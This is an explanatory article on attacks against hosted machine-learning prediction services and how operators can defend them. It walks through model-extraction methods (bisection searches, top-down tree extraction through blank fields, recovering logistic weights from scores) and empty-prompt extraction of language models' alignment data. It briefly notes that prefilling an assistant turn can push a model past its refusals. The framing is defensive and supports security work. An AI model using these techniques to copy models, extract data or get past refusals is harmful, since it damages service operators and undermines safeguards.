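# Machine-learning prediction services as attack surfaces: validating inputs and handling queries

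## How a prediction service handles a query

A machine-learning prediction service is a trained model that a company hosts on its servers and that clients use over a network. The client sends a query, such as the details of a loan application, and gets back a prediction, such as "high risk", but never receives the model itself. The industry calls this arrangement machine learning as a service (MLaaS). According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), such platforms usually offer a training interface, where a customer builds a model from its own data, and a prediction interface, which answers queries to the finished model, typically for a fee per query.

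The prediction interface has to be open to be worth anything, and what lies behind it is often confidential. A lender may have paid a good deal for its model and trained it on private customer records. A fraud filter stops working once fraudsters know its rules. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how sharp this conflict is: using nothing but the prediction interface, they copied models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, a machine-learning platform. (The victims were models that they had trained in their own accounts.)

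### One loan application, stage by stage

Suppose a lender has trained a model on past loans and hosts it on a cloud platform. An applicant fills in a form on the lender's website, and the website sends the model a query containing the applicant's age and years in their present job, and the loan's amount, term and purpose. The query then goes through six steps, which make up the serving pipeline.

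| Stage | What the service does with the application | What a hostile client can gain there |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Identifies the account, checks its permissions, counts the query against its quota | More queries than the operator meant to allow, by spreading them over several accounts |
| Validation | Checks that the expected fields are present and have the right type and size | Error messages that reveal which fields the model uses and which values it accepts |
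| Preprocessing | Turns the fields into the numbers the model reads and fills any gaps | An input that looks harmless in raw form and becomes something else after conversion |
| Execution | Runs the model on those numbers | Slow or failed service for everyone else, or control of the server through a software flaw |
| Response | Returns a label, often with a score or an explanation | Material for copying the model or for inferring facts about its training data |
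| Logging | Stores the query and the reply for billing, debugging and monitoring | Cover for a long attack, if the records do not tie one query to the next |

Platforms vary a lot in how much of this they do and how much they leave to the lender. On SageMaker AI, the current hosting product of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the lender does most of it. According to AWS's *InvokeEndpoint*, the reference page for the prediction call, the platform authenticates the caller, limits the body of the query to 6,291,456 bytes and then passes all of the data in the body to the model. The lender's own code has to check whether that data contains a loan application. That code is stored with the model in a container, a packaged program that AWS runs for the lender, and has 60 seconds to respond. If the container fails, the error reply has fields for the container's original status code and message, so a carelessly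 written error message in the lender's code can reach the caller.

According to the AWS documentation, each endpoint (the network address of a hosted model) belongs to one account and is not public. An outsider therefore reaches the model through the lender's website, and AWS receives only the lender's credentials, so the lender has to tell applicants apart. Data capture, which stores queries and replies, is off unless the operator turns it on. The caller can attach an identifier to the captured record, which helps an auditor trace a query but doesn't prove who sent it, because the caller chooses the value.

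Google's service for tabular data does more of the validation itself. Google Cloud's *Get online inferences and explanations* requires a value for every feature (input field) used in training, in the same format as in training. For models that customers supply themselves, Google Cloud's *Get online inferences from a custom trained model* requires input as structured JSON records for the predict and explain methods, but not for the rawPredict method. An operator whose checks assume JSON records has to make sure that rawPredict traffic passes equivalent checks.

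Preprocessing is easy to overlook because clients rarely see it. A model computes with numbers, so the service must convert "purpose: car" into, for example, a 1 in the column for cars and a 0 in the columns for every other purpose. This conversion is called one-hot encoding. By default, Amazon's 2016 service also sorted each numeric field into bins that held equal shares of the training data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such conversions generally map many different raw inputs to the same numbers. A check on the raw query therefore examines different data from what the model receives.

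### Two models for the execution stage

Logistic regression is about the simplest model a lender might host. It multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of input numbers, w the list of weights, w·x the sum of their products and b the constant. An invented model has two inputs, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1: loan size relative to income, with weight 2, and years in the present job, with weight −1. Its constant b is −0.7. For an applicant with the values 0.5 and −0.2, the total w·x + b is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, so p = 0.6225, a 62% probability of default. The model returns "high risk" whenever p exceeds one half, which is exactly when the total is above zero.

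The formula runs backwards just as easily. Its inverse is the logit:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The inverse of the logistic function maps 0.6225 back to 0.5. A client who chose the input x and receives the score p therefore has a linear equation in which only the weights and the constant are unknown, which makes a returned score very useful to someone copying the model.

A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to an input until it reaches an end point called a leaf, which carries a label and often a confidence score. An invented loan tree might first test whether the amount exceeds 5,000 and then, for larger loans, whether the term exceeds 24 months. Applicants who request 1,000 and 4,000 get identical replies if they reach the same leaf. The reply can change abruptly at a threshold, so requests for 5,000 and 5,001 may get different replies. The logit does not help here because the score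 is not a smooth function of the input, but the score can still identify the leaf. Tramèr and colleagues trained a tree on German Credit, a public data set of 1,000 records about loan risk, and only two of its 26 leaves shared the same label and confidence score.

### The attacker and the attacker's goals

From here on, the attacker is a client with a valid account who uses only documented functions. Stolen passwords, bribed employees and data-centre break-ins are also real threats, but they call for ordinary security work and have little to do with how a service answers queries. Tramèr and colleagues likewise made no attempt to get around authentication or access control. The client already knows the names and types of the fields, which are needed to write a query. In 2016, BigML also supplied each field's range, mean and standard deviation.

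Model extraction, or copying the model, has the most obvious financial motive of the attacker's goals. The attacker collects answers, uses them to build a copy called a surrogate, and stops paying for queries. A rival might resell the surrogate. If a platform recovers the cost of training through later query fees, a customer could train a large model there cheaply, then copy it and avoid the fees. The number of queries an attacker can make or afford is called the query budget.

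Other attackers want data about the people in the training set, or the inputs of clients who share the same server. Others want to find an input that the model gets wrong, such as a fraudulent application that it scores as safe. Some only want to exhaust or crash the server, by sending queries that need an unusual amount of computation or that trigger a fault. The most ambitious want to take over the server, typically through a flaw in the code that unpacks the query. From there they can reach everything else, including the model.

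Achieving one of these goals can help an attacker achieve another. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a face-recognition model trained on 40 people. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face from the model's scores, but it needed about 20,600 queries per person, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries, then worked on the copy offline and recovered all 40 faces with about a twentieth of the traffic. Extraction can therefore lead to a loss of privacy as well as commercial harm.

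### Form, meaning and policy

Input validation includes checks of form and checks of meaning. Checks of form test whether a query has the permitted types, shape and size, such as whether the amount is a number, the record has five fields and the body is under the size limit. A programmer can write these checks without knowing what the model is for. Checks of meaning test whether the values are plausible and consistent with each other. For example, a loan application that gives the applicant's age as 19 and their time in their present job as 25 years would pass every check of form, even though no such applicant could exist. Writing a rule to catch this requires an understanding of lending, and a rule that is too strict will reject honest applicants with unusual lives.

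Policy checks concern the client more than the content of the query. They determine who may ask what, and how often. A common mistake is to count requests rather than records. Most platforms accept batch queries, in which one request carries many records. BigML's list of features advertises batch predictions for "thousands or millions of data points", available since November 2013. A limit of 100 requests an hour does little to restrict a client if each request can hold a million rows.

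A query can pass all three kinds of check and still serve an attack, because the attacker learns by comparing answers. For example, two applications might differ only in the amount requested, with one asking for 5,000 and the other for 5,001. Both are well formed and plausible, and an honest applicant might well send both to see whether borrowing a little less would help. If the answers differ, the client has found a threshold of the tree.

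Tramèr and colleagues used such comparisons to build a complete attack. They uploaded their German Credit tree to BigML as a black-box model, which other users could query but not download, and attacked it from a second account. They varied one field at a time and repeatedly halved the interval between two values until they found where the answer changed. With 1,722 complete queries, sent over about 17 minutes, they recovered every path of the tree exactly. BigML's minimum charge at the time was between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription, so the copy would have cost less than nine dollars, and leaving fields blank made the attack cheaper still. None of the queries needed to be malformed or absurd. A strict quota would have slowed the attack, but a quota that low would also have hindered any lender with more than a handful of applicants a day.

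### How good is a copy?

The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original model agree. It differs from accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model is right: a surrogate could predict actual defaults better than the original does and still have low fidelity. The figure also depends heavily on which inputs one tries, so Tramèr and colleagues define two versions. Write f for the original, g for the surrogate, and let d be 0 where their labels agree and 1 where they differ. Then, for any set S of inputs:

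fidelity on S = 1 − (sum of d(f(x), g(x)) over all x in S) / (number of inputs in S)

For fidelity on realistic inputs, S is a test set of records like those in the training data. For fidelity on uniform inputs, S is a set of random inputs, drawn so that every permitted value of each field is equally likely. Tramèr and colleagues found that 10,000 such inputs were enough for a stable estimate. To compare scores as well as labels, they replace d with half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' class probabilities.

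Fidelity on realistic inputs can differ from fidelity on uniform inputs because real inputs cluster. Few 19-year-olds ask for the largest loan on the shortest term, but a uniform draw produces such applicants as often as any others. When Tramèr and colleagues copied multiclass logistic models from labels alone, fidelity was higher on realistic inputs than on uniform ones, apparently because most real records lay far from the boundaries between classes, where a slightly wrong copy still gives the right label. The opposite happened with a decision tree for spam, where one copy agreed with the original on 100.00% of uniform inputs but only 87.20% of real emails. The attack had probably missed some of the small regions where real emails cluster and uniform draws almost never land.

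The figure an auditor should care about depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants free loan scores needs a copy that works on ordinary applicants. A rough copy may be enough to help an attacker slip a strange input past the model, even though this would seem to require accuracy on inputs that honest clients never send. Tramèr and colleagues cite work from the same year by Papernot and colleagues, in which surrogates with only about 80% fidelity on test data were good enough for crafting inputs that fooled the original network.

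### The services of 2016 and of 2026

In 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all let customers upload a table of data, train a model on it and query the model over the web. All four returned confidence scores with their labels and answered queries with missing fields. Amazon gave its scores to 16 significant digits. Only BigML let users download a model. Google and BigML let model owners charge other users for predictions, so a paying user who extracted a model directly threatened its owner's business.

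Three of those four products are gone or closed to new users. Google shut down its Prediction API on April 30, 2018. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Studio (classic)* lists August 31, 2024 as that product's retirement date and Azure Machine Learning as its replacement. Amazon Machine Learning no longer accepts new users, and AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?* directs them to SageMaker AI. BigML is still in business, and its current documentation describes much the same behaviour as before. The service treats any field the client leaves unselected as missing, and it returns a confidence, a probability or an expected error with a single prediction. However, batch output now omits these scores unless the client asks for them.

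Most of the systems that Tramèr and colleagues attacked have disappeared, but some of the features they exploited remain. Google's tabular service now requires complete records, but the example reply in its documentation gives a class score of 0.928652400970459, which has fifteen decimal places when a loan officer might need two. The service also offers explanations on request, as does SageMaker AI, where a caller can override the operator's setting for when to return them.

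The larger change since 2016 is that the same platforms now rent out language models. Google moved Vertex AI, its machine-learning platform, into a new product on April 22, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). By October, the Google Cloud catalogue included Google's Gemini 4 Argon and models from Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. A query to such a model goes through the same six stages as the loan application, but their relative importance changes. The input is free text, which preprocessing splits into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model produces its reply one token at a time. A token's log-probability corresponds to the confidence score. Checks on the input's form catch much less, since almost any text is a permitted query.

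Execution costs the operator far more, and the client partly determines how much. Gemini 4 Argon has a limit of 1,048,576 tokens for input and output, and the client can choose between low, medium and high levels of "thinking", the reasoning that the model does before it answers. Operators therefore rely more on policy checks. Google sorts pay-as-you-go customers into tiers by how much they spend in 30 days, with the highest tier starting above $50,000, and it restricts a version of the model for defensive cybersecurity work to approved customers. A refusal can also reveal something about the policy behind it. Since September 29, 2026, operators who set rules for AI agents on Google's platform have been able to show users a fixed denial message instead of the reason.

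## What to do with empty and incomplete queries

Real records have gaps. In BigML's example, someone predicting diabetes has a patient's glucose level and body mass index but no blood pressure reading. Loan applicants also leave boxes blank, and a lender's older records may predate a question on the current form. A service can reject an incomplete query with an error, fill the gap with a substitute value (imputation), or have the model predict from the fields provided.

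Honest users mostly care how accurate the answer is. The operator also has to consider that a client who leaves a field blank on purpose may learn things about the model that would be much harder to learn from complete queries. The extreme case is the empty query, which has every field missing.

### Reject, impute or answer anyway

Rejection is the easiest policy to explain and audit, but it leaves the client to deal with the missing data. If a form requires a number, people will usually enter one, whether or not anybody measured it. The sample output in BigML's documentation includes a patient with a body mass index of 0.0, which is impossible and evidently stands for a missing measurement. The model predicts no diabetes for this patient with a confidence of 0.9356, the second highest of the nine patients in the sample. A check that every field is present would accept this record. Catching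 it requires checking that the values are plausible, for example by setting a minimum for each field.

Imputation, or filling in missing values, keeps the service usable when queries are incomplete. The usual substitute for a missing number is the column's average in the training data. Many services first standardise their numbers by subtracting the column's average and dividing by its spread. H2O.ai, a company that sells modelling software, notes in *Missing and Unseen Levels Handling* that filling in the average is then equivalent to filling in zero. But imputation can reward people for leaving out unfavourable information. An applicant who started their job two months ago can leave the length-of-employment field blank, and the model will treat them as if they had been there for the average time.

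Some models learn from missing values instead. H2O.ai's boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, treat a missing value as a separate value. If past applicants who left out their job history defaulted more often, the model can learn this pattern. This only works while people leave the field blank for the same reasons as before, and applicants may well change what they leave blank once they learn how it affects their score.

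Whether a model can make a prediction from partial data depends on how it computes one. Logistic regression needs a number for every term of its sum, but a tree can stop partway and still return a prediction. IBM's *Handling missing values* describes how the company's scoring software treats each type. For some trees, the software sends a record down both branches wherever the value needed to choose between them is missing, and aggregates the leaves that the record reaches. If a tree comes from another company's product and has no instructions for missing values, the software stops at the first node that needs the missing field and returns that node's prediction. For a logistic regression from another company's product, it uses a substitute value if the model file defines one, and otherwise makes no prediction.

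### What current services do

Since January 2014, BigML has offered two strategies for handling missing fields in decision trees. With "last prediction", the tree stops where it needs the missing field and returns the prediction and confidence at that point. With "proportional", it combines the predictions of all the branches below that point, weighted by how the training data divided among them. In BigML's dashboard, whoever requests the prediction picks the strategy. For batch predictions, the requester can also replace missing numbers with the field's mean, median, minimum or maximum, or with zero.

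The dashboard also has a "predict by question" option, which prompts for one field at a time and stops as soon as the model can make a prediction. With a single tree, the questions follow a path from the root to a leaf. This is harmless when the user owns the model, but a lender who offered the option to the public would show applicants the tree's structure, one branch at a time.

Google requires a tabular query to include a value for every feature but doesn't specify what that value must contain. According to Google Cloud's *Data types and transformations*, the platform treats empty strings, infinite numbers and text such as "NAN" as null during training, but treats a single space as a real value. For classification and regression, the model learns a representation for nulls in categorical and text fields, and it can use a true-or-false flag for nulls in numeric ones. The model may therefore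 have learned to handle missing values even though the interface forbids them in queries. A model trained on a CSV file also takes every value as a string, so a client can easily send "nan". An operator who relies on the completeness rule should test how the endpoint handles such values.

Different methods of one service can also handle the same missing data differently. A user of Google's explanation feature reported on the Google Issue Tracker that the service returned a prediction for a record with an empty array, but that a request to explain the prediction failed with "list index out of range". This is a raw programming error that the service should not have returned to a client.

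BigQuery ML, Google's tool for training models inside a database, fills in missing values at prediction time. It replaces a missing number with the column's mean and assigns missing categorical values to an extra category, according to Google Cloud's *Automatic feature preprocessing*. A category that was absent from the training data gets a weight of 0. So an operator who moves a model from one Google product to another may unintentionally change how it handles missing values.

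On Amazon's SageMaker AI, the policy for incomplete queries depends mostly on the model's container. AWS's *Common data formats for inference* includes a dense request format, which lists every value in a fixed order, and a sparse one, which lists only some positions. One sparse example gives values for 5 positions out of 2,000. If the model counts words, it can safely treat the other 1,995 as zero because those words don't occur. But a loan model that treats an unlisted income as zero will assess the applicant as having no income, when the figure may only be missing. A validator that receives only the sparse record cannot distinguish a true zero from a missing value.

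Individual AWS tools also differ in how they handle missing values. In *how to pass null nan values into the dataframe*, an AWS re:Post thread about five years old, the SageMaker team announced that its version of XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, should now accept empty strings and "NaN" in CSV data. AWS advertises that Autopilot, its automatic model builder, fills in missing data by itself. According to AWS's *Preview your model*, the Canvas tool infers missing values from adjacent ones while it builds a model. Neither of these last two statements establishes how the tool handles a missing value in a live query, so the operator has to test that as well.

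The best evidence on Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning comes from users' complaints about failed queries. Adams (2021), in *Azure ML*, described an endpoint, built with Azure's visual designer, that returned a 500 server error because features were missing. A 500 code normally means that the server is at fault, so a client's software may keep resending a query that can never succeed, and the operator's monitoring may record an outage. A code for a bad request would be more accurate. Xu (2024), in *Creating an automated ML endpoint service, calling with an error*, reported a similar rejection from a model that Azure had built automatically. The caller saw only that an unexpected error had occurred in the scoring script, while the name of the missing column was in the log. This keeps internals from outsiders, but it left a legitimate developer asking for help on a forum. Since clients already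 know the field names, naming a missing field in the error reveals very little.

### How an empty query exposes a tree

In 2016, BigML's trees used the "last prediction" method for missing fields. Internal nodes had a label and a confidence score, as leaves did, and a tree that needed a missing field stopped and returned those of the current node. Tramèr and colleagues realised that a client could leave fields blank to stop the computation at a chosen depth, then use the label and score to identify the node where it stopped. They called the resulting attack "top-down" because it recovers the tree layer by layer from the root.

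As an example, an invented loan tree accepts fields for income in thousands, home ownership and age. The root has a score of .61 and splits on income at 40. Applicants with incomes up to 40 reach a leaf with a score of .83. The others reach a node with a score of .74, which splits on home ownership. The attacker knows the fields but nothing about the tree.

| Fields the attacker fills in | Reply | Where the tree stopped |
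|---|---|---|
| None | High risk, .61 | Root |
| Age 30 | High risk, .61 | Root |
| Home owner | High risk, .61 | Root |
| Income 0 | High risk, .83 | Leaf for low incomes |
| Income 100 | Low risk, .74 | Node that tests home ownership |
| Income 100, age 30 | Low risk, .74 | Same node |
| Income 100, home owner | Low risk, .90 | Leaf for owners |
| Income 100, renter | Low risk, .58 | Leaf for renters |

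The empty query returns the root's tag. Filling in only age or only home ownership returns the same tag, but filling in income returns another node's tag, so the root must split on income.

The attacker then has to find the threshold. An income of 0 gives .83 and an income of 100 gives .74, so the change lies somewhere between them. Trying 50 gives .74, which rules out the upper half. The next tries are 25, 37, 43, 40 and 41, and the last two give .83 and .74, which places the threshold at 40. Each query halves the remaining interval, so an interval of 100 never needs more than seven queries (2^7 = 128), and this search took six. The attacker then fixes income at 100 and repeats the procedure one layer down, where home ownership is the field that matters.

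Attackers didn't have to search for the splitting field on BigML, because its replies included it. Each reply had an entry called "fields", which listed the fields in the query and those that the tree had tested. When a query stopped early, the list included the field whose value was missing. In the example, the reply to the empty query would have listed income, and the attacker could have skipped the queries about age and home ownership. This information might also help an honest client, since it shows which missing answer would improve the prediction. But BigML could have left it out of replies to strangers without changing its predictions.

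To measure how much the blanks helped an attacker, Tramèr and colleagues downloaded eight trees from BigML's public gallery and attacked each twice on their own computer, once using only complete queries and once using the top-down method. They discarded any information in the local replies that the online service would have withheld. The last two trees in the table predict a number, and the rest predict a class.

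| Tree | Leaves | Distinct tags among leaves | Queries, complete only | Queries, gaps allowed | Uniform fidelity, complete only | Uniform fidelity, gaps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 29,609 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 4,013 | 86.40% | 100.00% |
| GSS Survey | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 2,752 | 99.61% | 99.65% |
| Email Importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 4,081 | 99.90% | 99.99% |
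| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 21,808 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 1,150 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Medical Cover | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 1,788 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Bitcoin Price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 7,390 | 100.00% | 100.00% |

On seven of the eight trees, leaving fields blank cut the number of queries by a factor of 1.5 to 4.3, because the attacker can examine an internal node once and use the result for all the leaves below it. An attacker limited to complete queries sees only leaves, and has to vary every field at each new leaf to find out which ones matter there.

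Steak Survey, a small data set about how Americans like their steak, is the exception. The top-down attack needed about 10% more queries there than the complete-query attack, but the extra queries were worthwhile because its copy agreed with the original on every input tested. The tree's 193 leaves share only 28 distinct tags. The complete-query attack changes one field and checks for a new tag, so it misses a split whenever the leaves on both sides have the same tag. It finished early because it missed most of the tree. The top-down attack also copied the spam tree more accurately, raising fidelity on real emails from 87.20% to 99.70%.

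The "proportional" strategy would have interfered with this attack. Suppose that just over three in five past applicants had incomes up to 40. An empty query still returns a 61% probability of high risk, now as a weighted average of all the leaves. But filling in "home owner" alone lowers it to about 55%, and "renter" raises it to about 67%, even though the root tests income. A change in the reply therefore no longer identifies the root's splitting field. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this strategy, and an attacker might find another way to separate the leaves' contributions to the averages. The strategy offers no protection if the client can switch back to "last prediction".

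### Amazon's hidden bins

The models that Amazon hosted in 2016 were logistic regressions, so they had no tree for an attacker to traverse. Amazon's preprocessing still made an attack harder, because it split numeric fields into bins. Each bin had its own weight, and an outsider did not know the boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues used the same halving search to find them by locating the points where the score jumped. Because each bin held an equal share of the training records, the boundaries also reveal information about the data. If income has ten bins, for example, the boundaries are the income deciles of the lender's past applicants.

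The attacker next had to work out the weights, and Amazon's handling of missing fields made that easy. When a query omitted a field, the service set all of that field's bins to zero, which removed the field from the sum. An attacker could therefore omit fields to get equations with a single unknown.

In a simple example without bins, a logistic model has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of 0.5. An empty query leaves only the constant, so the total is 0.5 and the score is .622. Setting only the first input to 1 gives a total of 2.5 and a score of .924. Setting only the second to 1 gives a total of −0.5 and a score of .378. The attacker recovers the three totals by applying the logit to the unrounded scores, then subtracts the empty query's total from the other two to get the weights, 2 and −1. With bins, the attacker does the same for each bin in turn.

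Amazon's documentation did not explain how the service treated missing fields. Tramèr and colleagues guessed, tried an extraction based on the guess, and checked whether the copy matched the original, so leaving the behaviour undocumented gave little protection. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, copying a model that predicts income from the census records in the Adult data set took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and 15 cents, including the search for the bins. Two smaller models with binning took 278 and 644 queries. All the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

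Filling gaps with the average also leaks information. Suppose the same two-input model replaces a missing first input with its training average, and the attacker already knows the weights and the constant. A query with the first input blank and the second set to 0 returns a score whose logit is 0.9. Since 0.9 = 2 × average + 0.5, the average must be 0.2. With one such query per field, the attacker can learn the mean of every numeric column. A mean over thousands of customers reveals little about any one of them, but a lender may not want competitors to know the average income of its borrowers.

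### How much does rejection help?

For a plain logistic model, rejecting incomplete queries achieves almost nothing. An attacker who can't leave a field blank can enter a zero instead. The complete inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return the same three scores as before. If the service does not permit zeros, three other suitable records will work, as a later section explains.

Rejecting incomplete queries probably won't stop a competent attacker from copying a model with binned inputs, although it removes a convenient shortcut and hides the individual weights. Tramèr and colleagues remark that without blanks it can be difficult to build a system of equations with a unique solution. Every complete query switches on exactly one bin per field, so adding 1 to all the income weights and subtracting 1 from the constant would leave every reply unchanged. Either version of the model would serve the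 attacker, because the two agree on every query the service accepts. With two fields of ten bins each, the attacker can score one baseline record and then move one field at a time into each of its nine other bins. Given full-precision scores and known bin boundaries, those 19 queries determine the answer to every complete query. Searching for the boundaries doesn't require blanks either.

Decision trees benefit more from rejecting incomplete queries, though how much varies. The top-down attack on the German Credit tree took 631 seconds on BigML's live service, and rejection would have added less than seven minutes. At the same half-second per query, rejection would increase the time to copy the IRS tree from about four hours to about fourteen, giving the operator more time to notice. For the Steak Survey tree, it would have prevented a perfect copy with these methods. The operator can estimate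 the benefit in advance by counting how many leaves share a label and score, because an attacker limited to complete queries will miss more of the tree when more leaves do.

The operator can reject some incomplete queries and accept others. An empty query contains no information about any applicant, so the service can reject it without affecting honest users. For other incomplete queries, the training data are a reasonable guide to which fields to require. If every past record has an income, a live query without one is odd, and the service can make the field compulsory. If a tenth of past applicants left out their job history, rejecting such queries would turn away real customers. Each compulsory field brings the top-down attack closer to the complete-query version, but the choice of field matters. In the example tree, making income compulsory would hide only the root's own score, since the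 attacker could still bisect income while leaving home ownership blank.

Another compromise is to answer incomplete queries with a label and no score. The attacker then gets far fewer distinct tags, and an honest client may have little use for a precise score based on half the data. The effect on tree extraction is unmeasured, because Tramèr and colleagues did not try to extract trees from labels alone.

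### BigML's reply

Tramèr and colleagues told the affected companies about their results in February 2016. After *Wired* covered the research, BigML responded in *Hype or Reality?*, a post by atakancetinsoy on the company's blog, that the attacks posed no threat to its platform. Owners could already download their own models and paid nothing for predictions from them, so they had no reason to steal them. BigML accepted that if a user charged others for predictions from a hidden model, a paying customer might try to copy it. But nobody was charging at the time, and the only hidden models on the platform were those the researchers had put there.

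BigML also thought that much of the research was obvious. Anyone who can query a model can use it to label data and then train a rough copy, just as someone who looks up enough air fares can reproduce an airline's pricing. The company considered the exact recovery of trees academically interesting but limited to single trees, since more complex models, such as forests of many trees, could be copied only approximately. BigML added that it could easily detect and slow the systematic searches needed to copy a complex model, that owners could raise their prices until copying became too expensive, and that the law would increasingly provide a remedy.

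BigML's point about who was exposed in 2016 is fair, and it matters to anyone who cites these attacks as evidence of actual harm. Its proposed defences are weaker. The owner of the German Credit tree would have to charge all customers, including honest ones, about $8.70 per prediction to make a 1,150-query copy cost $10,000. BigML also claimed that forests are harder to copy and that it could detect searches, but it gave no measurements for either claim. Tramèr and colleagues suspected the same about forests but had not tested it. BigML did not discuss incomplete queries or the "fields" entry, the parts of the attack it could have changed most easily. It still offers the "last prediction" strategy.

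### Empty prompts to language models

A query to a chat service can also have missing parts, even though a language model has no table of fields. Before the model reads a conversation, the server puts it into a chat template, which marks where each turn begins and whether the user or the assistant is speaking. A client might send an empty message or an assistant turn that stops mid-sentence. If the service accepts raw text, a client can also leave out some role markers. The model continues from whatever it receives, so by default it answers from partial input, as BigML's trees do.

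Zhangchen Xu and colleagues turned this into a method for producing training data in *Magpie* (2024). They gave Llama-3-Instruct, a Meta chat model whose weights anyone can download, only the part of the template that comes before a user's message. The model wrote a plausible user request, then answered it as usual. By repeating this, they collected 4 million requests with responses. They used a selection of 300,000 of these to train the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. On some tasks, the result was comparable to Meta's own instruction-following version, which Meta had trained on about 10 million examples and further trained on feedback.

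The text a model generates from an empty or incomplete prompt can reproduce its training data. In *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models* (2025), Barbero and colleagues prompted open models with parts of the chat template and used a model that turns text into vectors to compare the output with known training examples by meaning. They estimated that approximate string matching would have undercounted the extractable data at least tenfold. The models readily reproduced examples from the later stages of their training, including reinforcement learning. A base model trained on the extracted data recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. Companies spend a lot of money on this kind of data, so an empty prompt can expose something commercially valuable without revealing any of the model's weights.

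Both studies used open models, where the experimenter controls every token of the prompt. Hosted chat services usually accept a list of labelled messages and write the markers themselves, so a client cannot simply leave one out. Anthropic's interface also returns an error for an empty block of text. With Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic stopped accepting conversations that end in an unfinished assistant turn. Developers had used such turns to force a reply into a particular format, and some lost a convenient tool. But a client who writes the first words of the answer can also make the model start by agreeing to a request that it would otherwise refuse. (A later section covers edited conversation history more generally.)

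Rejecting an empty chat message is as easy as rejecting an empty loan application, provided the check covers the whole message, since a user may send a photograph without any text. Operators who host an open model with standard serving software face more risk. Programs such as vLLM offer an endpoint for raw text completion alongside the one for chat, and the raw endpoint applies no template. Clients who can reach it can send the kind of prompt that *Magpie* used, even if the chat endpoint rejects empty messages.

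## Checking and converting inputs before they reach the model

Preprocessing a loan form takes little code. The service needs much more if the lender also asks for a photograph of a payslip or a video of a house and uses a language model that accepts images to extract the details. The server then has to decompress the files, resize the pictures, cut them into patches and match them to the text of the query. Much of the decompression happens in libraries written in C or C++, where one wrong length can let data overwrite adjacent memory.

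An input can crash the code that checks and converts it, and on a shared server that crash affects every client. Even when the code runs without error, the model can receive something quite different from what the service checked.

### The order of checks

For the payslip upload, a sensible order is:

1. Size. Count the bytes of the request as they arrive, and stop reading at the limit.
2. Type. Check that each field holds the right kind of value and that each file is in one of the few formats the service needs, judging by the file's first bytes instead of its name.
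3. Shape. Read the width and height from the file's header and compare them with a minimum and a maximum. If clients can send arrays of numbers, check the length of every dimension.
4. Count. Limit the number of images, video frames and records.
5. Consistency. Check that the fields agree with each other, for instance that a message with places for two pictures comes with two pictures.
6. Decoding. Only now unpack the files.

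The early checks need very little code, so they offer little to attack. The decoder is the most complicated part, so as few hostile files as possible should reach it. The byte limit alone can't protect the decoder, because a small compressed file can expand to a very large size. For example, a blank image of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels fits into a PNG file of under two megabytes but takes up 1.2 gigabytes of memory at three bytes per pixel.

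The steps overlap a little, because reading a header is already a small piece of decoding. The client wrote the header, so the width in it may be false. The decoder therefore needs its own memory limit, and the service should compare the decoded image with the header. Accepting only two or three formats also prevents an attacker from reaching the library's other decoders.

### Four inputs that crashed vLLM

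vLLM, the open-source serving program, offers a well-documented set of examples. The table gives five of its flaws with their numbers in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| What vLLM failed to check or protect | CVE number | First affected version | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of an image | CVE-2026-22773 | 0.6.4 | 0.12.0 |
| Full shape of an embedding | CVE-2025-62372 | 0.5.5 | 0.11.1 |
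| Number of video frames | CVE-2026-34755 | 0.7.0 | 0.19.0 |
| Image placeholders without images | CVE-2026-44222 | 0.6.1 | 0.20.0 |
| Error text and video decoder | CVE-2026-22778 | 0.8.3 | 0.14.1 |

The last flaw is by far the most serious. Version 0.14.1 fixed it, but a client could still crash a server running that version by sending too many video frames or a misplaced piece of text.

A one-pixel image could trigger the first flaw. Programs store a colour image as a three-dimensional array, some with the colour channels first and others with them last. An array of size 1 × 1 × 3 could therefore be one pixel with three channels, or a strip three pixels wide with one channel. According to OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, vLLM's image processor for the Idefics3 family of models wrongly treated the channels as coming first. It then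 miscalculated the number of patches, and a later step tried to divide 9 items into a group of 17. Nothing caught the resulting error, so the whole engine stopped.

The entry suggests rejecting images below a minimum size and catching the error where the division fails, so that the server refuses the image and keeps running. The size check addresses only this flaw. Catching errors also helps with unforeseen bad inputs if they cause an ordinary program error, but not once a faulty decoder has corrupted the server's memory.

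Clients could also send vLLM an embedding, the list of numbers into which a model converts an image, instead of the image itself. vLLM checked how many dimensions the array had but not how long each one was. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026), an array of the wrong length crashed the engine even when the model did not support embeddings as input. For such models, the code did include a check, but it ran so late that a failure stopped the engine. Before the fix, operators could restrict the server to trusted users or turn off everything except text, but the second option meant giving up image input.

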